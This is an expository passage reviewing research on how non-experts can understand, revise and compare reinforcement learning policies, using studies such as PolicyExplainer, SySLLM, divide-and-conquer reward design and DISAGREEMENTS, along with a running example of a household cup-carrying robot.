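Mishra and colleagues had access to every state in their examples, so they could let the tree grow until its fidelity reached at least 99%. Even then, in up to about 100 of StackBot's 10,368 states, the program would justify an action that the robot does not take. The program could easily compare the tree's action with the robot's before answering and warn the user if they differ. A robot that works from camera images is a harder case, because nobody can list its states and the features have no names.

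### What the students understood

The researchers tested PolicyExplainer on ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning. Some knew other kinds of machine learning, so the group was likely better prepared to understand the explanations than typical owners of household robots would be. Each student studied nine explanations in PolicyExplainer and nine in a text interface that the researchers had built from Hayes and Shah's code. All the explanations were about a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid. The students said when they thought they had understood each explanation, and the table gives the average time this took in seconds.

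| Question | PolicyExplainer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| Why not? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

The averages for text exclude several trials in which students gave up because the explanations were too wordy. Students also rated PolicyExplainer far higher than text for understanding, trust and mental effort. The two sets of ratings did not overlap on understanding or effort.

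The text interface listed every condition for an action, while PolicyExplainer showed a selection, so the comparison does not establish that pictures work better than words. Three short sentences might have worked as well as three coloured lines. Students who finished a trial interpreted every explanation correctly with both interfaces. Mishra and colleagues did not ask them to predict what the taxi would do in a new state.

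The evidence on StackBot is weaker still. Students saw it only in a final ten-minute session, when they could explore all three of the study's simulations with PolicyExplainer. All ten found StackBot the most interesting, and one singled out the "why not" question as useful. The researchers report that the explanations helped students make sense of the robot's odd behaviour, but they did not test this or compare the explanations with just watching the robot.

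Three HIV researchers also tried the interface on a simulated policy for choosing drugs, with someone familiar with the system operating it for them. One asked whether the policy could adapt to a doctor's response. PolicyExplainer does not support this, so a doctor who disagreed with a recommendation could find out when the policy would make that recommendation but could not change it.

### Running the tree that people read

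If the robot runs the readable tree itself, there is no mismatch between copy and original. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that works this way. A user describes a policy in ordinary language, a neural network translates the description into a decision tree, and reinforcement learning improves the tree. The system then presents the result as a tree, a short program or templated sentences.

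Translating a description into a tree can introduce errors before any learning has taken place. Tambwekar and colleagues collected 400 pairs of trees and descriptions from Mechanical Turk workers. Their network reproduced the whole tree correctly for 87% of descriptions in a taxi task and 81% in a motorway driving task. Someone who sees only the final tree cannot tell whether an unexpected branch was mistranslated or learned. Showing the tree from before learning as well would help.

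Learning also requires a less readable kind of tree. An ordinary branch gives a yes or a no, which the learner cannot adjust gradually. Tambwekar and colleagues therefore use branches that produce a number between 0 and 1:

$$D=\sigma\bigl(\alpha(p^{\top}x-c)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the list of features, *p* gives each feature a weight, *c* is a threshold, α sets how sharply the branch switches, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The policy mixes the actions at all the leaves according to these numbers. After learning, the program converts the branches into plain tests.

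The conversion can make the policy perform worse. In the taxi task, the driver chooses between a city with traffic and a village where passengers may take a while to appear. Suppose, as an invented example, that a learned branch sends the taxi to the village whenever the traffic delay is longer than the wait. A test on a single feature, such as "traffic delay over 10 minutes", can only approximate this rule. With a delay of 15 minutes and a wait of 30, the learned policy would send the taxi to the city, but the converted tree would send it to the village. A larger tree would make fewer such mistakes but take longer to read.

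Developers then have to choose which version to run. If the taxi runs the converted tree, the user can read exactly what it will do, but it may earn less reward. If it runs the learned version, it keeps the reward, but the user is once again reading a copy. The relevant performance figure for a "readable" policy is therefore the converted tree's.

Tambwekar and colleagues also tested how usable people found the different forms and how well they could apply them. They conclude that people need both trees and language, and that systems should adapt the form to the person. But even a perfect tree gives only one action at a time, so a reader could still miss a loop like the one between the kitchen and the bedroom in the toy search.

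### Summaries written by a language model

A language model can describe habits that extend over a whole run, such as following the right-hand wall. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, and Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, present two versions of a system that produces such descriptions. For most of the agents they studied, it works like this:

1. Run the policy 50 times and record what the agent perceives, what it does and the reward so far.
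2. Turn each step into text by fixed rules, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward.
3. Give the text and a description of the task to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo in these studies, and ask for a summary of the policy. If the log is too long, have the model summarise parts of it first and then combine the results.
4. Generate several summaries, measure how close each is in meaning to the average, and keep one from the middle of the ranking. Those closest to the average tend to be vague, while those far from it tend to dwell on details.

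The last step partly protects against a single odd summary, but not against an error the model makes every time. The log can also miss rare behaviour because it covers only a small set of runs.

The agents solved grid puzzles or played Crafter, a survival game that resembles Minecraft, and none was a robot. In one puzzle, three agents had to find a key and unlock a door. The first had learned with a wide field of view and the second with a narrow one, while the third chose its actions at random. The random agent is a useful control because a model could write a convincing account of a sensible agent from the task description, without using the log. The model's summary of the random agent instead described unstructured behaviour, including repeatedly opening and closing doors for no purpose.

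### Looking for invented claims

To look for false claims more systematically, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students with experience training such agents. These experts watched about two minutes of video for each agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into individual claims, and the experts then judged the model's claims that were missing from their own summaries. A match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and an unsupported claim 0.

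The model's summaries covered 84% of what the experts had written. Their precision, the average score of the model's own claims, was also 84%. At that precision, a summary with ten claims would score about 8.4 out of 10, which could mean one false claim and one half-right one, or three half-right ones. This is respectable for a draft, but the error rate is high for someone who plans to change a robot's reward based on a single sentence.

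All the experts rejected the claim that one agent frequently checks for walls in its path and on neighbouring squares. The agent always receives an image of the squares around it, and no video could show which squares affected its choice. In other cases the experts may have been too strict, since they had seen only two minutes of behaviour and the model had been given 50 runs. They may also have been too lenient, because it is easier to agree with a plausible explanation than to come up with one.

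Precision is also a poor guide to whether a summary gives the right cause. The highest score, 93%, went to the summary of an untrained agent that played Crafter by choosing actions at random. The summary correctly reports that the agent keeps trying to make tools without the materials, but it attributes this to a failure to understand what the tools require and to learn from past attempts, rather than to random choice. A user who believed this explanation might add a reward for gathering materials, when the remedy would be to train the agent.

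Admoni and colleagues also compare claims with performance statistics, which is a weak test. For example, they compare the claim that an agent consistently "jumps" a gap in a strip of lava with its success rate of 100%. Agents in this puzzle cannot jump and have to walk through an opening. "Jumps" may just be careless shorthand, but a 100% success rate would fit any description in which the agent reaches the other side.

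### People preferred the text but did not identify agents better

The same researchers compared the written summaries with highlight videos made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the program that picks varied clips of important moments. After exclusions, the study had 192 participants, recruited through Prolific. In the first task, they watched two minutes of an agent's full runs, then rated a written summary and a highlight video of the same agent. The text scored higher on all eight measures, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants thought it better reflected the agent's policy.

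The order of tasks may have favored the text, because participants had just seen the agent in action and a second video had less to add than a page of interpretation. An owner who has not yet seen the robot move might value the video more.

In the second task, each participant received only one kind of summary. For each of the three door-unlocking agents, they had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, and the difference between the two was not significant on any question. The odds ratios in the 2025 version by Admoni and colleagues are 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither kind was consistently ahead. These results don't support the idea that people understood the agents better because they liked the text more, though they don't prove that text and video are equally good.

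On the question about the agent with the narrow view, people who had read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. This is a concern when someone has to decide whether to let a robot work in a kitchen.

Participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. Several valued it for explaining the agent's reasons, and one believed it had revealed the agent's code. The language model had received only observations, actions and rewards, not code, so any reasons it gave were guesses, just as a viewer's would be. The summary saved viewers from having to guess, but it also made the model's guesses look like knowledge of how the agent worked internally.

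Admoni and colleagues propose attaching clips to each pattern described in the text, so that readers can see it in the agent's behaviour. This would expose claims about habits that never occur. It would be less effective against exaggeration, because an agent that turns towards the nearest key only half the time could still be shown doing so in one clip. A count from the log would be more informative. A program could find every step at which the agent saw a key, count how often it moved closer, and print "46 of 50" beside the sentence, with a clip of one of the four exceptions. Someone who wants to revise the policy will probably learn more from the exception. This works only for claims that a program can turn into a test. A program couldn't test claims about what an agent "understands", which is a good reason to leave them out.

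### Checking a belief against the policy

A viewer can also check a written explanation, or their own theory, by asking what the robot would do in one state. The program runs the policy in that state and shows the action. The answer cannot misdescribe the policy, but it covers only that state and doesn't explain why the robot would take that action.

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, tested how much this freedom to ask helps. They recruited 24 people at Rice University, most of whom had no experience with robots, and gave them three simulated robots to learn about. One carried out rescue tasks in a fixed order of priority, one drove to numbered doors, and one sorted rubbish from a conveyor belt. For each robot, participants saw 25 examples of a state and the robot's action there. The examples came about in one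 of three ways:

- A program chose them all, using the method of Huang, Held and colleagues for picking behaviour that reveals a robot's goals.
- The participant set up every situation.
- The participant divided the 25 between their own situations and lessons of five consecutive steps, which a different program chose.

Each participant used all three methods, one per robot, and the researchers varied the order. Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's action in 20 states and ranked its objectives.

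They got 75% of the predictions right on average. The mixed method led to higher scores than the fixed lessons for every robot, with the largest gap for the sorting robot (90% against 68%). But the teaching method had no significant overall effect on predictions (p = 0.17) or on the ranking of objectives (p = 0.22). Only eight people used each method with each robot, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The mixed method also added the option to ask and used another program to choose lessons, so even a significant gap would not have shown which of these differences mattered.

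Qian and Unhelkar also claim in their abstract that interactive teaching can reduce the time people need to form an accurate picture of an agent, but their results do not establish this. Everyone received the same number of examples, and the paper reports how accurate people were afterwards, not how long they took or how many examples they needed to reach a given accuracy.

With the second method, people set up all the situations themselves, and they did about as well as those who also had lessons, so the program's choices added little that participants could not find on their own. In the final survey, 92% rated their own examples as important for learning, and three quarters wanted both their own examples and the program's, in a mix they chose themselves. One participant wrote that the program's lessons helped them think of new cases to test.

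Participants had the most trouble with the robot that drove to doors, although it had only 400 states and the sorting robot had about 80,000. It often drove backwards when people expected it to turn round and drive forwards. People would not ask about reversing if it had not occurred to them. A written summary that mentioned it could have made them consider it, and one or two examples would then have shown whether the summary was right.

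## Turning what was seen into a revision

A viewer who has found a fault still has to decide what to change. Suppose a household robot carries cups from the kitchen to the living room, and in a preview it passes 30 centimetres from a person standing at the counter. Its owner wants it to keep a metre away. The owner could change the reward, add a constraint, give new instructions and demonstrations, or edit the policy so the robot does something else at that spot. Any of these could correct the run the owner watched, but they don't work equally well when the person stands in the hall or walks across the robot's path.

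### A separate reward for each room

The simplest change to the reward is a penalty for passing close to a person, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for the extra time it takes to go round the person at the kitchen counter. The owner sets the penalty to 10, and the robot goes round. In the hall, though, the only way round is through the garden, a detour that takes 6 points off its score, and the owner would rather it squeezed past. With a penalty of 10, it goes through the garden. The owner cuts the penalty to 1, and the robot squeezes past in the hall but again passes too close to the person in the kitchen.

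Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and left the compromise to a program. The program does not take the numbers literally, because a penalty of 3 would have produced the same path through the kitchen as a penalty of 10. It treats the path that each reward produces as evidence about the reward the person really has in mind:

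$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta_{1},\dots,\tilde\theta_{N})\propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta R(\xi_i;\theta)\bigr)}{Z_i(\theta)}$$

θ is a candidate for the true reward, $\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward the person wrote for environment *i*, and $\xi_i$ is the path it produces there. $R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is what that path would earn under θ. β measures how reliably people write rewards that produce good paths, and $Z_i$ scales the probabilities of all the rewards a person might write so that they add up to 1.

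For the cup robot, suppose there are three candidates for the true penalty, equally likely at first. Suppose also that β is 1 and that half of the possible settings lead to each path. The owner's two rewards send the robot round the person in the kitchen and past them in the hall.

| True penalty | Chance of a reward that goes round in the kitchen | Chance of a reward that squeezes past in the hall | Probability after both |
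|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 99% | 23% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 12% | 10% |

The program plans with the average of the candidates weighted by these probabilities, about 3.7. The robot therefore behaves as the owner wants in both rooms. In a room the owner never considered, it will go round a person whenever the detour loses it less than 3.7 points.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on Mechanical Turk workers, 30 in a gridworld and 60 with a simulated robot arm. The arm task resembles the cup robot's problem. People used sliders to weight the gripper's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. They did this once with a separate reward for each environment and once with a single reward for all of them. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average across the two studies. Regret in new environments, which is how far the robot fell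 short of the best possible reward, was 69.8% lower. People also found the separate rewards much easier to write.

Some of this gain could come from the inference and not from splitting up the task. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards. Separate rewards still led to significantly lower regret in both studies.

The follow-up experiments, all in the gridworld, covered a wider range of problems and found a smaller benefit. Separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret than a single reward. They helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two features, the single reward was already easy to write, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as the single one. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. An owner would therefore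 do best to pick a handful of rooms that contain different things, such as one with a person and no vase and another with a vase and no person.

The screen showed participants the desired path, whereas a real owner has to decide what they want and imagine it. The arm also used a motion planner, which could compute a new path after each adjustment, but a learned policy might need an hour of training each time. Ratner and colleagues expect their approach to be especially useful when retraining is slow, because it should take fewer rounds of tuning.

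A penalty based on distance to people is the most general repair because it applies wherever the robot detects a person, including in rooms the owner has never previewed. But it can work only if the reward's features include that distance.

### Choosing from a map of behaviour

Owners who know what they like when they see it may prefer to skip the numbers. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Reward Tuning*, describe a tool that trains first and asks afterwards. It works in this order:

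1. Train one policy that takes the reward weights as an extra input, so that it can act well for many different rewards.
2. Draw random sets of weights and record a run for each.
3. Measure how similar the runs are and place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar runs close together.
4. Let the user select a group of points. The tool plays sample clips from the group and displays its range of weights, along with charts of the robot's movements over time.
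5. When the user has narrowed the search to one set of weights, train the policy further with those weights.

In their example, the user wants a simulated walking figure to do the splits. One cluster on the map contains figures that keep their bodies straight and fall over, and its weights favour straight legs and an upright torso. The other contains attempts at the splits. Some of these end with the torso on the ground, and the user filters them out by requiring the torso to be above the ground at the end of the run.

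For the cup robot, the map might show one cluster of runs in which the robot passes close to the person, one in which it goes around them, and one in which it stops and waits. The owner would see the waiting behavior before choosing a large penalty, rather than after an hour of retraining. However, if the reward has no term for distance to people, no choice of weights will reliably make the robot keep its distance.

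Shi and colleagues tested the tool only on simulated users. After 15 selections, these users' scores averaged 0.954 out of a possible 1, against 0.929 for choosing between pairs of clips. With a different model of how users make mistakes, the scores were 0.972 and 0.904. These simulations assume that the map perfectly represents what users care about and that users can judge the average quality of a whole cluster. A real person has to watch several clips to judge a cluster, so one selection may take much more effort than one comparison between two clips. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool requires some skill in visual analysis. MDPvis, an older visual tool for debugging MDPs, is likewise aimed at specialists.

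### Rewards that fit only what the user watched

A user who adjusts a reward until the preview looks right has tested it with one learning program and in a few situations. Such a reward can be *overfit*. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) use this term for a reward that does better than some alternative with the learners the designer tried it with, but worse across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

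Researchers used a gridworld game in which an agent should spend as much time as possible fed. Food and water are in different corners, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). In a 200-step game, one reward kept agents fed for an average of about six steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and 47 steps with 0.8. An owner who never touches the discount factor could still have this problem if a software update changed it.

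Thirty people then each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. All had used reinforcement learning in research or taken an in-depth course on it, and most were graduate students, so they were experts compared with the owner of a household robot. Booth and colleagues could assess overfitting for 22 of them and found it in 15 (68%). Each of these 15 had tried and dropped a reward that did better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms.

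That figure is probably somewhat high. A dropped reward counted as better if it kept the agent fed for four more steps per 200-step game. The average participant tried about four rewards, so the three dropped ones had nine chances to pass this low threshold. Some differences were extreme, though. One participant dropped a reward that kept a standard agent fed for 28 steps per game and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2 steps.

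A second result matters more to people who judge a policy from clips. Of the 30 participants, 83% submitted a reward that was correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% submitted one that was correct for opposite corners. The game chose a new layout for each training run, and about a third of the layouts had opposite corners. A participant who trained an agent only once with their final reward would therefore probably not see how the agent behaved in the harder layout.

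One of these rewards shows how a specification can pass a test with the food near the water and fail one with the food far away. It gave 0.5 points for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, 1 point when it was neither, and −0.05 when it was both. Thirst returned with a 10% chance at every step. By a rough calculation, if the food is three steps from the water, a trip to eat gains about 3.6 points over staying put, and walking back thirsty loses 1.5. If the food is nine steps away, the trip gains only 1.9 and the walk back loses 3.4, so the best policy is to stay beside the water, hungry, and collect half a point per step.

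According to Booth and colleagues, this happens because people score each situation by how good it seems and forget that rewards add up. Of the experts, 83% reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The cup robot's owner could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they set a penalty of 2 points for every step spent within a metre of a person. Passing at normal speed takes four such steps and loses 8 points, so the robot takes a detour that loses 6. But if it can drive twice as fast, passing takes two steps and loses only 4, so it rushes past the person instead. To prevent this, the owner would have to penalise speed near people as well.

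Some gaps will not appear in any preview. *Inverse Reward Design (2017)* gives the example of a robot whose designer never thought of lava. The robot's terrain-recognition program was trained without examples of lava, so its reading there is meaningless, the reward based on that reading is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. Similarly, if the cup robot's detector was trained without examples of people sitting on the floor, a well-chosen penalty for passing close to people may not apply to someone sitting there. The paper proposes treating the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, as Ratner and colleagues later did, and having the robot act cautiously where that evidence is ambiguous.

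### Rules with a price in seconds

The cup robot's owner might find it more natural to draw a line round the kitchen counter and forbid the robot to cross it. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) gave people an interface for such rules in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*. On a map of a simulated factory, 31 participants drew one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid and areas with a speed limit. They drew 21 rules on average.

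People often cannot foresee the drawbacks of their rules. The system therefore begins by following every rule as strictly as possible, then shows the user up to 20 pairs of paths. One path in each pair is the best so far, and the other usually saves time by breaking a rule. The user sees how long each path takes and which rules it breaks, then picks one.

The system uses these choices to estimate how many seconds each rule is worth. It assumes that users prefer the path with the lower cost:

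$$C(P)=t(P)+\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(P)$$

where *t* is the time the path takes, $\phi_k$ is the number of map segments on which it breaks rule *k*, and $w_k$ is the unknown weight of that rule. (Roads also have a negative weight, which rewards the robot for using them.) Suppose that going round the forbidden area at the counter takes 60 seconds and cutting through one segment of it takes 35. If the owner chooses the long way, the rule must be worth at least 25 seconds to them. If they choose the short cut, it is worth at most 25. Each answer excludes some weights, and the system looks for a new path that would be the best one under the weights that remain.

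All but one participant accepted at least one alternative, and participants chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons. The average task took 1.81 times as long as it would have without any rules before these choices, and 1.55 times as long afterwards, an improvement of 14%. People whose rules had added the most time gained the most.

The faster routes may not be what users wanted. The system starts with all rules at full strength and can only weaken them, so accepting an alternative will usually save time. The screen gave a figure for the time saved but not for the disturbance to people working nearby. Participants rated their specifications between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the study, so there is no sign that they thought the revision had improved them much. The robot's movements also became less predictable because it had more routes to choose from.

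The choices were sometimes hard to interpret. Four participants gave answers that contradicted each other under the cost formula. Some had rejected a path because it broke an important rule, although they would have accepted its minor violation of another, and the system could not identify which violation had caused the rejection. Almost half of the participants wanted to edit their rules after seeing the paths, but the interface did not allow this. Wilde and colleagues suggest showing the robot's behaviour while people are still drawing. Most participants came from an engineering faculty and ten had used the system before, so other users might need this feedback even more.

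The system applies what it learns about a rule to every route, including routes the user never compared. This saves work, but an owner who once lets the robot cut past the counter to save 25 seconds may have allowed it on other errands too. A robot should not break a rule that protects someone from injury to save time. Wilde and colleagues recognise that some rules are mandatory, and an interface could let users lock them.

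A forbidden area reliably fixes the cup robot's behavior around a person who always stands in the same place. It does nothing for the same person in the hall, and it sends the robot on a detour when the kitchen is empty. The virtual cylinder that a headset user places over a bowl has the same limitation, since it stays put when the bowl moves. A rule defined relative to the person, such as a minimum distance, would also work in other rooms, but the robot would need to detect people reliably.

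### Instructions for the structure, demonstrations for the strength

An owner might also tell the robot to keep away from people and show it how. The driving study by Zhu and colleagues used instructions to set the policy's structure and demonstrations to set its weights, which determine how strongly each feature affects the result.

When a user adds an instruction, a language model lists the relevant features, describes the new structure in English, plans the connections and writes the policy as a short program. It also guesses starting values for the weights. Training then adjusts the weights to match the policy's actions to the user's demonstrations as closely as possible. The user can delete an instruction or demonstration, and the system rebuilds or retrains the policy without it.

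Given the instruction "keep away from people", the language model might produce this rule for the cup robot:

$$\text{sideways shift}=w\times\max(0,\;1-d)$$

where *d* is the distance to the person in metres. With *w* = 1, a robot half a metre from someone moves 50 centimetres aside. With *w* = 0.1, it moves five. A written summary that the robot "moves aside when a person is less than a metre away" is correct for both, because the language model wrote it before training. If the owner adds a demonstration, the policy changes and the summary stays the same. Adding the trained number to the summary would show that the robot barely moves.

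The demonstrations also limit what an instruction can achieve. Zhu and colleagues write that if a user says "go fast" but drives slowly, the policy will treat the slow speed as fast, and that the system cannot go faster than the demonstrations when told to. If the owner steers the cup robot past people at 40 centimetres because the controls are awkward, the robot will learn that 40 centimetres counts as keeping away.

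Both groups' policies in the study drove about equally well on the training track from a normal start, but the group with instructions needed 44% less demonstration data. Its policies' average speed was also 8.1 points higher than the other group's on new tracks, 8.5 points higher from unusual starting positions and 11 points higher when the researchers added random errors to the controls. For comparison, the average on the training track was about 50.

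To test whether the instructions mattered, the researchers retrained policies on the same demonstrations with a structure that the language model had produced without the user's instructions. These policies did worse in every test. So did ordinary neural networks that received features based on the user's instructions but had no such structure. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the user's instructions with a policy simple enough to use them.

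Users could choose where each demonstration or test run started, and some demonstrated different parts of the track separately because they could not drive a whole lap reliably. Policies improved by about 1.2 points with each round of teaching. The summaries helped some people phrase their corrections. For example, one participant read that the policy used a value called "border" to detect sharp corners, then used the same word and a threshold for it in a new instruction.

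However, people did not foresee how well their policies would transfer. Those who had given instructions expected about the same performance on new tracks as those who had not, although their policies performed better there. With 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in expectations. But participants had watched the car on only one track, so they had little to base a prediction on.

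An instruction telling the cup robot to keep away from people applies in every room, just as a penalty for getting close to them would. A demonstration without an instruction is less certain to carry over to other rooms. If the owner demonstrates only in the kitchen, the robot may learn to swerve at the counter whether or not anyone is standing there.

### Patching the moment that went wrong

A policy edit is attractive because the owner can point to the exact moment of the fault. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) presents an editor of this kind for an automatic player in a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The user pauses the game, scrolls back to the frame where the mistake begins and asks why the automatic player acted as it did, or why it didn't do something else. The editor answers with a template sentence that gives the features that mattered, how safe the action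 is, the action and the goal, for example running right to make progress because an enemy is still far away. The user then corrects the sentence with drop-down menus, for example to jump right and kill the enemy.

The system turns the corrected sentence into a patch as follows:

1. Set up a small practice area that matches the features in the sentence.
2. Have the player begin with the suggested action, then mostly follow its old policy with some random actions. Increase the share of random actions each time it fails.
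3. Reward only the goal the user chose, and stop after three successes.
4. Compute a policy from this practice and use it to replace the old one in every state that matches the features in the sentence.

This takes between five and 30 seconds. The user can then let the game continue and see what has changed.

Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning, eight of whom had a background in computer science, tried the editor. The researchers designed a level on which the player failed in three places. Twelve of the 13 repaired the player so that it finished the level, and the three repairs took about 25 minutes on average. Most participants said it was important to find the exact frame where the unwanted behaviour began.

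Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to fix the same faults by changing the reward and training eight new players, each for three to seven hours. Two still had all the faults, and the other six had only one, running into enemies when there were coins overhead. The researchers suspect that an inaccurate model of the game, not the reward, caused this fault. If so, a patch can repair behaviour without anyone knowing the cause, but the cause remains in situations that the patch does not cover.

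The study had no group that edited the player without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed. It also tested the repairs only on the level they were made for. Five of the 13 people could not make all the changes they wanted. Some wanted changes that the available features could not express, and the researchers note that patches make it difficult to change the player's overall style. Patches with conflicting goals can also produce new faults if they cover similar states.

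The number of states a patch changes depends on which features the user leaves in the sentence. Suppose the cup robot's states record the room (four options), whether a person is near, at medium distance or far, whether that person is on the left or right, and whether the robot is carrying a cup. That makes 48 states. The owner sees the fault when a person is near, on the left, in the kitchen, and the robot is carrying a cup. If the owner keeps all four features, the patch changes one state and the fault remains in the hall. If they keep only "near" and "left", it changes eight states, and the robot moves to the right in every room.

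If the owner keeps only "near", the patch changes 16 states, and in eight of them the person is on the right. A robot that practised only with someone on its left could swerve into the person it should avoid. The preview of the original scene would look correct in all three cases. An editor could reduce this risk by showing the owner a few other states the patch will change, starting with those least like the original scene.

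### Asking which differences should matter

Users cannot choose features from a menu when the policy works directly from camera images. Suppose the cup robot keeps a metre away from family members but passes close to a visitor in a white coat. To the owner, the robot seems rude to visitors. But the cause might be the coat, the visitor's height or the bag in their hand, and the policy has no labelled features that would show which.

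*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (2023)* presents a method for finding the cause of a failure by changing the scene. The user says whether a run succeeded and, if it failed, gives one demonstration of what the robot should have done from the same starting point. The program then changes visual concepts in the scene, such as the colour or shape of an object, and runs the policy in each altered version. It selects the smallest change that brings the robot's actions close to the demonstration. This requires no access to the policy's internals and no knowledge of which colours and shapes appeared in training.

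In the example, the program might find that the robot keeps its distance whenever the coat is blue. It can then ask the owner whether the colour of a coat should matter. The owner knows nothing about neural networks but can answer this immediately. If they say no, the program can copy the demonstration with coats in many colours and train the policy on all the copies.

Like a policy edit, this starts from a single failure, but it revises the demonstrations. It covers far more cases than a patch for white coats would, because one answer applies to every colour the program can produce. It works only for differences that the program can put into the scene. If the policy failed because the visitor walks with a stick, and the program can change only the colours and shapes of clothing, it may produce no explanation or a wrong one.

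A wrong answer applies just as widely. An owner who is asked whether it should matter that a person is in a wheelchair might say no, meaning that the robot should be equally polite to everyone. The robot would then learn to pass a wheelchair user the same way it passes someone who can step aside.

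## Checking whether a revision made the policy better

After a revision, the user must decide whether to keep the old policy or the new one. Suppose the cup robot's owner has just set the penalty for passing close to a person to 10. A replay of the kitchen scene makes the revision look like a success, but it can't show the unwanted detour from the hall through the garden because it repeats only the situation the owner set out to fix.

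Comparing two policies is a different task from understanding one, because the owner can ignore the rooms where both behave alike. The owner only needs to know where the policies differ and which does better there.

### Finding where two policies part

Summarizing each policy separately, for example with HIGHLIGHTS, can fail to show how two policies differ. Two competent policies often have the same important moments and act alike in them, so both summaries might show the robot turning away from the stairs. If the summaries show different places, the viewer can't see what one policy would have done in the places shown for the other.

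Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, present a program called DISAGREEMENTS that looks for states in which two policies choose different actions. It works as follows:

1. Run one policy, the leader, in a simulator. At each step, check which action the other policy would take.
2. When the actions differ, let the other policy take over for a few steps and record where it goes.
3. Return to the state where they parted and continue with the leader.
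4. After ten simulated runs, swap the roles and repeat, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. Rank the disagreements and show the top five, with both continuations on the screen at once.

Many disagreements are harmless. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, and a few seconds later both are in the same place. The program therefore ranks disagreements by where they lead:

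$$\text{importance}=\left|V(s_1)-V(s_2)\right|,\qquad V(s)=V_1(s)+V_2(s)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states that the two policies reach after the same number of steps. $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two policies' estimates of how good a state is, taken from their Q-values and rescaled from 0 to 1. If the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.8 for one end state and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other, the importance is 1.2. If both cars end up in the same place, it is 0. The program also leaves out clips that largely repeat each other.

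Amitai and Amir tested this on 74 Mechanical Turk workers with three automatic players of Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The players averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. One group saw the disagreement clips, and the other saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each player. The disagreement group picked the better player significantly more often for all three pairs. A single clip seems to have misled the HIGHLIGHTS group. It showed the best player hopping back and forth between logs, and participants called that player indecisive.

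In another experiment, 45 people compared simulated cars trained with different rewards, such as one for keeping away from other vehicles and one for driving fast in the right-hand lane, and judged which car showed more of a given trait. The disagreement clips led to significantly better answers for one of the two pairs, but Amitai and Amir attributed this mostly to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show one car only in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, people did somewhat worse with the disagreement clips, though not significantly. In some of these clips, the car rewarded for keeping a clear road ahead had no traffic in its lane, so it drove fast and seemed less inclined to keep its distance than it was.

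The car experiment better matches the situation of someone who has changed a reward, because the cars differed more in what they had learned to favour than in skill. But it supports the method much less strongly than the Frogger experiment does. Both experiments also changed two things at once, because the disagreement clips showed both policies on one screen and were also taken from different moments. Showing both policies on one screen at randomly chosen moments might have helped too.

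### Did my corrections help?

The participants in those experiments had no part in making the policies they compared. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) asked people to judge updates that followed from their own feedback. The agent moved around a grid, gaining 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these scores.

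Each person went through five rounds. In each round, they watched the agent on one board, then reviewed the run and supplied a better action wherever they disagreed with the agent's. The program had six policies, trained in advance with different rewards. Rather than train the agent on the corrections, it looked among the policies close to the current one for the policy that agreed with most of the person's corrections so far. The participants, who had been told that updates could make the agent worse, then saw a side-by-side comparison of the old and new policies, which differed by group, and chose one policy.

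| Group | Display after each update | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A notice that the agent had changed, with no choice | 69 |
| Same board | Both policies on the board the person had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on one of 18 boards, picked at random | 76 |
| Contrast board | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The researchers recruited 308 people through Prolific and analysed data from 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They scored each choice on whether the chosen policy was better on the board the person had corrected, and on whether it was better on average over all 18 boards.

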